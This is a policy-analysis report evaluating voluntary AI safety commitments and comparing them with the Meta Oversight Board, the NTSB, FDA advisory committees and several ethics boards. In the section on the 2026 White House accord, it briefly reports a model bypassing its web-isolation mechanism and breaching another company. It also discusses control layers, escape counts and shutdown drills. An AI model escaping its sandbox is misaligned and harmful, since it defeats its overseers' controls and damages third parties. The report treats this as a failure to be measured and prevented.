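A company can keep a promise and get no credit for it because it published no evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that keeps 24 of the 30 promises but documents only 16 of them would score 53 percent, the same as a company that keeps 16 and documents them all. The 17 percent average for protecting model weights is especially hard to interpret, because publishing details of a company's defenses may help attackers. But at least one company met each of the three indicators for that commitment, so the others could probably disclose more than they did.

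Published documents can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks because they wanted each company to control its own score.

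Scores for vaguely worded commitments depend heavily on the scorer's judgment. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's reward program for reporting flaws excluded flaws in its models, although the commitments covered them. He also thought the commitment's wording was so loose that a program excluding many such flaws arguably complied. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for this commitment as of the end of 2024. OpenAI may have widened its program by then, or the scorers may have read the commitment more generously.

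Even a perfect record of what companies did after signing would not show what they did because they signed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had good commercial reasons to advertise anyway. OpenAI had described outside red-teaming of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it made any promise to the White House. Estimating the effect of signing would require scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that did not sign:

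effect = (change in signers' average score) − (change in non-signers' average score)

If the early signers had risen from 45 to 69 percent while comparable non-signers rose from 25 to 40, the pledge's estimated effect would be 24 − 15, or 9 points, and most of the signers' final score would be unrelated to it. This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment within six months of signing, partly to clarify what they changed. Anthropic already has a page that matches its actions to its commitments, but such a page would need to separate new practices from old ones.

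### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were easier to check because one promise had a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, about 60 percent of the 20 signers.

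The publication dates suggest that the Seoul pledge had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so their compliance is not evidence of an effect. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the pledge's deadline. The White House scores contain no comparable evidence, though the publication dates show only that companies produced documents.

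It was harder to establish whether companies had kept their less visible promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing safety details only weeks later. Google replied that it was honoring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

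### Scorecards of general practice

Other scorecards judge companies against experts' views of good practice, regardless of what the companies have promised. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies got a D or slightly worse. Meta, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had signed the Seoul commitments, but their grades were almost the same as those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not. Signing evidently does not guarantee good practice, though there are too few companies here to show that it had no effect.

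Companies also seem to be disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and Klyman of Wang's team helped create, scores developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though changes to the indicators and the companies covered may explain part of the drop. If companies are publishing less, rescoring their pledges would produce lower scores even if their safety practices had not changed.

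### Pledges without sanctions in other fields

Gutierrez and Marchant (2021), in *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 634 examples of AI soft law, meaning published norms, codes or pledges that no court or regulator enforces directly. Only about three in ten publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcing or implementing their terms. Some of the others may have had one they did not publish, and any of these mechanisms may have gone unused.

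The best-known test of a voluntary commitment comes from the chemical industry. After a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the Canadian industry association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes for its members. The American association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part, but the early American program had no outside verification and no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. Members improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures more slowly.

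Their explanation is that a pledge without sanctions attracts companies that want its good reputation without having to change. Those companies can then hide among members that take it seriously. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that participation reduced accidents at chemical plants. A chemical company bears much of the cost of an explosion at its own plant, whereas much of the harm from its emissions falls on other people. If this explains the difference, AI companies should keep promises that protect their own property, such as model weights, more reliably than those that mainly protect the public.

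King and Lenox could make their comparison because US law already required plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined the program. AI has no equivalent public record covering both signers and non-signers, so researchers depend on what companies choose to publish.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The term refers broadly to AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, developers of frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

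1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

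The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal duties and, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The auditors report to the board, so outsiders may not learn their findings unless the company publishes them.

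*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signers had adopted several of the accord's practices before signing, and that leading developers' existing controls did not always work. In August, OpenAI disclosed that a model had bypassed the mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and then breached the AI company Hugging Face. A company in this position could satisfy the first layer on paper without making its models any safer.

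It is also hard to tell whether the accord led to more outside review. Anthropic widened METR's access in October, soon after signing, but METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, so the company might well have done so without the accord.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as signers, and says others could still join. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer among them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House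 accord. Microsoft and Mistral AI signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call.

Signers promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, and create a shared public repository. Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

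Other parts of the declaration require much less. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep this promise by continuing as before. The signers recognize the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc points out, so a company can report a very dangerous result and still release the model without breaking the declaration.

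### Evidence that would show an effect

Both pledges were still too new in early December for anyone to have measured their effects. Researchers could avoid one weakness of the White House scores by recording now what each signer already does, then looking for changes that existing practice would not explain.

| Promise | What a signer could point to without changing anything | Better evidence of an effect |
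|---|---|---|
| Internal controls (accord) | A description of its existing controls | Fewer escapes from test environments for the same amount of testing, as counted by an outsider |
| Outside auditor (accord) | An evaluator it already works with | A company hires its first auditor and fixes faults that it had not known about |
| Board committee (accord) | A committee that meets and receives reports | Records of a release that the committee delayed or changed |
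| Published evaluations (Paris Call) | The safety reports it already issues | Results of a kind that it used to withhold, in a format that allows comparison |
| Shutdown mechanisms (Paris Call) | A statement that it can stop a model | A drill in which an outsider watches the company stop a training run |

Google and Meta could serve as a comparison group for the Paris Call. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft began to publish standardized results in 2027 and Google and Meta did not, the declaration would be a plausible cause. As with the EU's code, though, companies that already planned to comply had more reason to sign. Changes would be more convincing if they cost the company money. A company that delays a profitable release because of an auditor's finding has probably done more than adopt the form of the advice, although it might have delayed the release without a pledge.

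### From pledges to laws

Defenders of voluntary commitments see value in them beyond immediate compliance. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 commitments were a good first step, because companies can adopt a pledge faster than a legislature can pass a law, and lawmakers can see how a possible policy works in practice. The signers intended to follow those commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

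Some pledges have since appeared in binding rules. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, much as companies had promised in Seoul, and the EU's code of practice asks for similar documents. Two parts of the White House accord, internal controls and outside audits, also appear in draft state and federal rules, according to The News International. This overlap is reasonable evidence that lawmakers draw on the same ideas, but weaker evidence that the pledges led to the laws, because the drafts may have come first or both may have come from the same experts.

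A pledge can also outlast a binding rule. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody rescinded the commitments companies had made to his White House. This advantage is modest because no one was monitoring whether companies still kept them.

The opposite danger is that a pledge makes a law less likely. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets the 2026 accord as a decision to keep to self-regulation. The signers left open the possibility of later laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" and by November had proposed binding legislation. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the presidential adviser David Sacks instead presented the accord as proof that the companies were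 "accepting responsibility". If Congress comes to share Sacks's view, the accord will weaken the threat of binding rules, and that threat is one of the few reasons a reluctant company has to honor the accord.

The defenders' case also depends on what a law adds to a pledge it adopts. Lawmakers who copy vague wording will have the same trouble as Wang's team in deciding whether a company has complied. California's law goes further than the Seoul commitments by letting the state fine a developer that does not follow its own published framework. If developers covered by the law follow their frameworks more closely than Seoul signers it does not cover, that would suggest how much the threat of a fine improves compliance.

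## Records of what became of published recommendations

Outsiders struggle to assess whether companies keep voluntary pledges because the pledges are loosely worded and nobody records what each company did about each one. Some advisers do keep such records, by numbering and publishing their recommendations and tracking the replies. The longest such record for a technology company is kept by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

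### Rulings and recommendations

The Oversight Board hears cases from users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals and from Meta itself. According to the Oversight Board (2024), its ruling on a post is binding unless carrying it out could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to the rules for all users, which Meta may refuse.

The Board often issues a binding decision and non-binding recommendations in the same case. In September 2026 it found that a deepfake video of a local politician in the UK contained hate speech against refugees, and overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board ordered Facebook that day to remove deepfakes of two people and made nine recommendations, all of which Meta could decline.

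The Oversight Board's binding decisions affect very little content. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* reports that the Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. A recommendation that Meta will probably reject can still do more good than a decision it always obeys. Suppose a badly written rule leads Meta to remove 10,000 harmless posts a month. A ruling on one of them restores that post and perhaps some identical copies. If a recommendation to rewrite the rule has a one in five chance of adoption, and the new rule would prevent half the mistakes, the recommendation will save 1,000 posts a month on average. In *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work*, Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights argues that effective oversight would need the power to make systemic changes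 to Meta's platforms.

Some recommendations seem to have had measurable results. The Oversight Board advised Meta to tell users more when it removes their posts after a government reports them as illegal. Over one year, the share of users notified rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). mr-branding's blog post *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025) cites the Board's finding that Instagram posts containing an Iranian protest slogan increased by 29 percent after one of its decisions. The notification figures are better evidence, because Meta controls whether it sends a notice, while the number of protest posts also depends on events in Iran. Neither comparison includes a similar platform that received no advice.

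### One set of replies, many acceptance rates

The Oversight Board and Meta publish similar acceptance rates but define them differently. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a rate of 74 percent for 317 recommendations, counting those Meta had implemented, was working on or said it already followed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives a rate of 80 percent for the 326 recommendations the company had answered by the end of 2025, but also counts those whose feasibility it had only promised to explore.

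Meta publishes its replies to the Oversight Board in a table, *Oversight Board recommendations*, and sorts them into five categories: implementing fully, implementing in part, assessing feasibility, work Meta already does, and no further action. When Meta updated the table on August 7, 2026, it had replied to 24 recommendations that year. The acceptance rate for those 24 varies widely depending on what counts as acceptance.

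| What counts as acceptance | Recommendations | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta did not refuse | 22 | 92% |
| Meta is implementing it at least in part, or says it already does it | 19 | 79% |
| Meta is implementing it at least in part, or assessing feasibility | 18 | 75% |
| Meta is implementing it at least in part | 15 | 63% |
| Meta is implementing it fully | 4 | 17% |
| Meta has finished implementing it, at least in part | 3 | 13% |
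| Meta has finished implementing it fully | 1 | 4% |

The last two rates are low partly because the replies were recent. But progress on older recommendations was also slow. Meta answered 17 recommendations in the second half of 2025, and at least eight months later the table still listed ten of them as under assessment. A deadline for replying evidently does not prevent delay if a company can meet it by saying that it is assessing the recommendation.

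Meta had fully carried out only one recommendation, which may have required little or no new work. The Board had asked it to give users a chance to reconsider a hateful post before publishing it, as Meta had done after an earlier recommendation, or to provide something comparable if it no longer did so.

Meta assigns these labels itself. The Oversight Board grades the results separately, and one of its categories covers recommendations that Meta reported implementing, or described as work it already does, without publishing evidence. The Board put a proposal for regular audits of automated removals in that category. The Board has also begun to state in advance what proof it will accept. For example, it said it would consider a recommendation on the language of warning labels implemented once Meta published a list of the available languages.

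In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta listed 89 recommendations by type. It had completed 8 of 16 on transparency, 7 of 30 on enforcement and 6 of 43 on policy. Publishing an explanation of a rule usually takes less work than changing the rule, which may account for much of the difference. An AI evaluator could get a high completion rate for its recommendations by asking mostly for better documents.

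### Recommendations on AI-generated content

In March 2026 the Board ruled on a fabricated video presented as footage of an attack on Israel, and made seven recommendations about AI-generated content. Meta replied on May 8, within the 60 days it allows itself. It refused to write a separate set of rules for AI content, and said it already did what the Board asked for in another recommendation. It agreed to carry out three in part, on detection tools, watermarks, and labels showing where content came from. It was still assessing the other two, on using its "High Risk" labels more widely and clearly explaining the penalties for users who fail to disclose AI content.

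The Board had asked Meta to look for dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners to report it. Meta replied that it already reviews likely false claims with experts before critical events. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board's co-chair, Mansour, objects that this works only for crises Meta can predict. A reply of "we already do this" can therefore mean either that the advice was unnecessary or that the company answered an easier request than the one it received.

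By August Meta had marked as complete the Board's recommendation to "invest in stronger detection tools". The Board had not said how accurate the tools should be, so an outsider cannot tell how much Meta improved them. METR's advice to enlarge a survey sample has the same weakness unless METR also gives a minimum size.

The Board's annual report lists Meta's labeling of AI content among the changes made in response to its recommendations, but Meta would probably have labeled a good deal of that content anyway. Meta had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and it announced labels for AI images in February 2024, one day after the Board published its first major ruling on altered video. The Board has a stronger claim to having changed Meta's policy on misleading altered videos that break no other rule. It had argued that Meta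 should label these videos instead of removing them. Meta accepted that argument in April 2024 and said it would stop removing videos solely because they were manipulated.

### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program and relaxed several of its rules. *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (The Star, 2025) reports that Meta allowed users to call gay people mentally ill and to refer to women as property, and that it stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* (Engadget) reports that Meta made the changes to fact-checking and moderation without the Board's input. These were probably the most important changes to Meta's rules since the Board began work, but they did not lower the rate at which Meta accepted the Board's recommendations,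 because there was no recommendation for Meta to refuse.

The Board responded in April 2025 with 17 recommendations and said that Meta had replaced fact-checking "hastily". It asked Meta to study how the new rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people and report back every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hateful conduct policy. In August 2026, almost 14 months after its first reply, Meta still listed both requests as under assessment.

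A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and researchers urged the Board's members to resign together. By Ekmekci and Lauermann's reasoning, a mass resignation would have been a stronger signal than another 17 recommendations, but it would also have ended the members' access to the company. The Board stayed. Meta had not consulted it on whether to replace fact-checking with notes that users add to posts, but later asked its opinion on extending the notes to other countries. The Board advised against introducing them where they were likely to cause harm until Meta could show that it had reduced the risk. In June 2026 Meta said it would implement the advice in part.

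### The letter to AI developers

On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board addressed an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), to the companies building AI. According to a summary by Sina Finance (2026), the letter argued that any oversight body needs members from varied backgrounds, must not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees. Members had made similar arguments before. Two wrote in Tech Policy Press that an oversight body should publish its decisions, its methods and the company's responses, a practice they called "open-source governance". In September another member, Nossel (2026), drew on experience at the Board to assess what AI oversight would need in *Tying Tech to the Mast*.

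The Oversight Board has an interest in whether AI companies take this advice, because it could gain work, funding and prestige if they decided that they needed outside boards. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) reports that in July the Board was already trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. On the day of the letter, the Board also announced research to guide all companies that use language models to moderate content (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

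The Oversight Board is not fully independent of Meta. Meta is the only funder of the Board's trust, according to a Just Security article that proposes an industry-wide fund. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back what it has paid in. But the money secures the Board's work only through 2028, according to co-chair Carozza in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, and after that the Board will presumably need Meta to pay again.

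The Board's experience with recommendations applies to AI evaluators more directly than its experience with rulings. Meta can restore or delete a post at almost no cost. An AI company could obey a ruling on one chatbot answer just as easily, and little would change, but a ruling on the release of a model could cost the company a lot of revenue. That Meta obeys rulings on single posts is therefore poor evidence that an AI company would accept a binding decision on a release.

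### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent future ones. It cannot compel anyone to act, but the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation made to the department. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give a timetable or the reasons for refusing.

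The NTSB, unlike Meta, grades the responses to recommendations it issued itself. It labels each response acceptable or unacceptable and can keep a recommendation open for decades. It has long reported that recipients acted favorably on about four fifths of its recommendations, which is close to the figures for Meta. The NTSB has less reason than Meta to grade generously, although a high rate also makes the NTSB look effective.

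Time to action varies enormously:

- After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB recommended closing a helicopter route when planes were using certain runways. The Transportation Department agreed the same day.
- After the fuel tank of TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, the NTSB recommended making the vapor in such tanks less flammable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the department, required this in 2008.
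- The NTSB first called for systems that automatically stop trains around 1970. Railroads finished installing them on the required lines at the end of 2020.

The advice probably had the least influence on the fastest response, because the FAA had already restricted helicopter flights in the area within days of the crash. The recommendation mainly helped make that temporary restriction permanent.

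The fuel-tank case is better evidence of influence, because the FAA resisted the idea for years. An industry committee concluded in 2001 that the equipment would cost far more than it was worth. FAA engineers then developed a simpler system, and the agency changed its position. The NTSB maintained its recommendation until the cost of following it had fallen. It may also have encouraged the search for a cheaper design, though the explosion gave the FAA a strong reason to look for one.

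Nearly four decades of publicly tracked recommendations from the NTSB did not persuade most railroads to pay for automatic braking. Congress made the systems mandatory a few weeks after a commuter train collided with a freight train in Chatsworth, California, in September 2008, killing 25 people. The recommendations gave lawmakers a remedy that experts had already worked out.

The NTSB has the most difficulty getting recommendations adopted when they would require a costly new rule for a whole industry, because regulators usually have to weigh a rule's cost against its benefits. Regulators may be right to refuse some of these recommendations. For example, the NTSB wanted children under two to have their own seats and restraints on planes. The FAA declined in 2005 because it expected the extra fares to make some families drive instead, which is more dangerous. If that estimate was correct,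 following the advice would have led to more child deaths, even though it would have raised the NTSB's acceptance rate.

### Drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs and other medical products, then makes its own decision. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against the committee in 22 percent of cases, and in three quarters of these it was stricter than the committee had advised. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided and when the question concerned a safety measure rather than the approval of a product. Media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference.

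A later study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng, Russo and colleagues, 2023), found more agreement. The FDA's actions matched 88 percent of votes from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved new drugs 97 percent of the time when a committee favored them, but withheld approval only 67 percent of the time when a committee opposed them. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the FDA is usually the stricter party. The difference may be partly because companies often return with more data after a refusal, so a drug counted as refused in one study can count as approved in another that follows it for longer.

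The best-known case in which the FDA overrode its advisory committee involved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of the eleven committee members voted that the main trial was not good enough evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved it the following June on different grounds, and three members resigned. The drug's maker later stopped selling it.

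On these figures, the FDA approved 97 percent of the new drugs that committees favored and 33 percent of those they opposed. The votes caused less than this 64-point difference, and possibly much less, because the drugs that committees oppose generally have weaker evidence behind them. FDA staff also write the questions and give members their own analysis before the vote, so agreement between the two may reflect the agency's influence on the committee. Comparing drugs that narrowly won a vote with drugs that narrowly lost would help estimate the vote's effect, as it did for shareholder proposals, but there may be too few such drugs for a precise estimate.

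The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Daval and colleagues counted 50 advisory meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. As with Meta in January 2025, decisions made without consulting the adviser do not affect the agreement rate.

### Features the successful advisers share

All three advisers address someone who has the power to act. This is probably necessary, because nobody can be blamed for ignoring advice addressed to "the industry". But comparing the three cannot show how much it helps, because they all do it. The comparison also cannot rule out that the addressee already had the same plan.

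The FDA agrees with its advisory committees about as often as Meta and the Transportation Department accept the advice they receive, even though it has no comparable duty to answer each vote, so a high acceptance rate does not require a duty to reply. But the FDA must decide on each drug application, usually within a year, and cannot postpone that choice indefinitely. Many of the Oversight Board's recommendations are for Meta to start something new, and Meta can keep assessing them. Advice on whether to release an AI model is similar to a committee's vote, but a developer could leave advice to improve its monitoring "under assessment," as Meta can with the Board's recommendations.

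Public tracking reveals delays, and requiring recipients to give reasons lets outsiders judge refusals such as the FAA's on child seats. Neither shows what the recipient would have done without the advice. Meta's "work Meta already does" category comes closest to showing this, and it covers 4 of the 24 replies from 2026. The Board counts such replies as successes, so its 74 percent figure includes changes that the advice did not cause.

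Technical standing has somewhat better support. The FDA follows its committees more often when their members agree, as one would expect if it learned from them. But experts also agree more readily on easy cases, in which the FDA would have reached the same conclusion by itself. The NTSB's records can understate its influence as well as overstate it, because manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations and may fix a fault before it publishes a recommendation.

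The most convincing cases are those where the recipient first refused publicly and later changed its mind, as the FAA did on fuel tanks. Even there, cheaper equipment may have mattered more than the advice. AI evaluators could collect stronger evidence with little effort. Before an evaluator delivers its findings, the developer could give a third party a dated list of the changes it already plans to make. Anyone could then separate the recommendations that matched the list from those that did not, and follow up only the second group. The developer might pad the list to look well prepared, but it would then have to explain why it never made the changes it had listed.

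## Case reports of advisory ethics boards

Few ethics boards have a public list of recommendations and replies like the one Meta keeps for its Oversight Board. Outsiders learn about the others from members' statements, news reports and a little academic research, often after something has gone wrong. Enough is known about four advisory bodies to compare their advice with what happened next. They advised Google, the police supplier Axon, an English police force and the city of Amsterdam, and none could stop a project.

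### Google's external council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an outside council to help it apply its AI principles to difficult issues such as facial recognition. *How Can We Know if You are Serious* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) describes the members as unpaid volunteers who were to meet four times a year and whose recommendations Google's developers could ignore.

The council never gave any advice. Google employees and others objected to one of its eight members, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her past statements about immigrants, gay people and transgender people. Another member resigned, and Google dissolved the council about ten days after announcing it, before it held a formal meeting, according to VentureBeat.

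The council's collapse is weak evidence about the effect of advice, because the dispute was about who sat on it and Google had no recommendation to follow or ignore. The employees who objected had no formal say, but they could cause the company a lot of trouble. Tens of thousands of Google staff had walked out the year before, and VentureBeat suggests that the company may have feared another campaign.

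### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the main American supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up a board of outside experts to advise on, but not approve, AI products for policing, according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon promised to discuss any ethically risky product with the board before launching it, and members agreed to keep unreleased products confidential.

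In 2019 Axon's AI ethics board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras and asked the company not to develop products that match faces to a database. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, replied that the company would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time", Complex reported. Members later credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

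Axon probably gave up little by agreeing to the advice on face recognition. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product. Public criticism also helped push other technology companies to stop selling face recognition software to police.

Axon's restraint lasted about six years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognize about 7,000 people on watch lists, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. Smith called the test "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. The board had wanted face recognition to work equally well across races first. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. The board no longer existed by then to assess whether Axon had met its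 conditions.

Axon's board broke up over armed drones. The company had asked it about a small trial in which police would use a drone carrying a Taser when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 members voted 8 to 4 against the trial. According to the Policing Project, the New York University center that staffed the board, the majority accepted that the drones might save lives and that Axon was willing to add safeguards, but thought it irresponsible to deploy them when some police agencies failed to enforce their own rules. The board also specified what controls a trial would need if Axon went ahead.

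On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. Axon's shares rose by nearly 6 percent. Axon's ethics board had never evaluated this use of the drones. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

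Three days later, a board member told Reuters that nine of the 12 members were resigning. Smith then said that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback" (Dastin and Dave, 2022, *Axon halts Taser drone work*).

### Why resigning worked where voting had not

Axon could disregard the vote without much consequence because few people knew about it. The board had only just begun to write its public report. The resignations came while the plan was in the news, and they showed Axon's customers and investors that most of its own advisers no longer trusted it.

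By resigning, each member also gave up as much as $15,000 a year in fees and early knowledge of what a major police supplier was planning. By Ekmekci and Lauermann's reasoning, giving these up should have made the members' protest more convincing than their vote. Their departure was more telling because they had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before.

Axon was also under pressure from sources other than the resignations. The board had already criticized the plan in public, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The digital rights group EFF had urged people to ask Smith tough questions in an online discussion that week. The timing suggests that the resignations mattered, but nobody can tell whether Axon would have paused without them.

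Friedman also said that the drones were at least a couple of years away on Axon's own best timeline, so the company gave up no immediate sales by pausing. Axon remained interested in the idea, saying in April 2023 that it saw longer-term opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" equipment. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. As of September 2023 it still had no Taser drone for sale.

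A board can use the threat of mass resignation only once. In September 2022 Axon introduced a new advisory council, which considers a limited number of products each year. One of Axon's executive vice presidents leads the council, although the company calls it independent. The Markup found no reports from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. The resignations may therefore have delayed one product but weakened the advice on later ones.

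### The West Midlands Police committee

West Midlands Police in England has a data laboratory that builds tools such as models for predicting who will reoffend. In 2019 the elected commissioner who oversees the force set up a data ethics committee to advise the laboratory. The committee can recommend that a project go ahead, go ahead with minor or major changes, or stop. It can also ask for more information or advise on tools already in use. The chief constable makes the final decision (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*).

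The laboratory returns to later meetings with answers and updates, and the commissioner's office publishes most of the papers, which show refusals as well as agreement. In replies published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020), a committee member had asked for outside legal advice on a project about modern slavery. The reply, which no comply-or-explain rule required, was that police lawyers had already given advice and that it was unclear what a second opinion would add.

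The best-known project to stop after the committee reviewed it was a national model for predicting who would commit violence with a gun or knife, which was developed with the force. In August 2020 Wired reported that a coding error had inflated the model's apparent accuracy, which fell from as much as 75 percent to less than 20 percent once the error was corrected. The committee advised against continuing with the model as it stood, and development stopped. But the developers had found the error themselves, and a model that inaccurate might have been dropped even without the committee's advice. The committee's main contribution may have been to make the failure public through its papers.

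Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people about the committee's influence. They concluded that such a committee can make police AI more valid and responsible, but only if it has a clear function, good administrative support and the visible backing of the chief constable and the commissioner. If so, the advice depends partly on the authority of the people who receive it. According to the University of Northampton, the study also found that the committee had supported operational policing without impeding it. That should reassure officers who fear delay, but a committee could not stop a harmful tool without impeding someone's work.

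Marion Oswald, who led the study, has chaired the committee since it began, and ten of the study's 26 interviewees represented the committee. They knew its work well but had reason to see it favorably. The researchers also tried to compare the committee's advice with the finished tools, which would be better evidence of changed practice. Of the six projects they chose, only two were in live use. One was a test version, and they could not view the other for confidentiality reasons. The committee may not have stopped the other four, because the laboratory builds some models only to test whether an idea works.

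### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's Participation Council, made up of welfare recipients and their advocates, advises the city on policies that affect them. In 2025 MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported that the council had opposed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Members feared discrimination, and some objected to treating applicants as suspects at all.

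An early version of the city's model wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data until the difference largely disappeared. The city then tested the model on real applications in 2023, against the council's advice.

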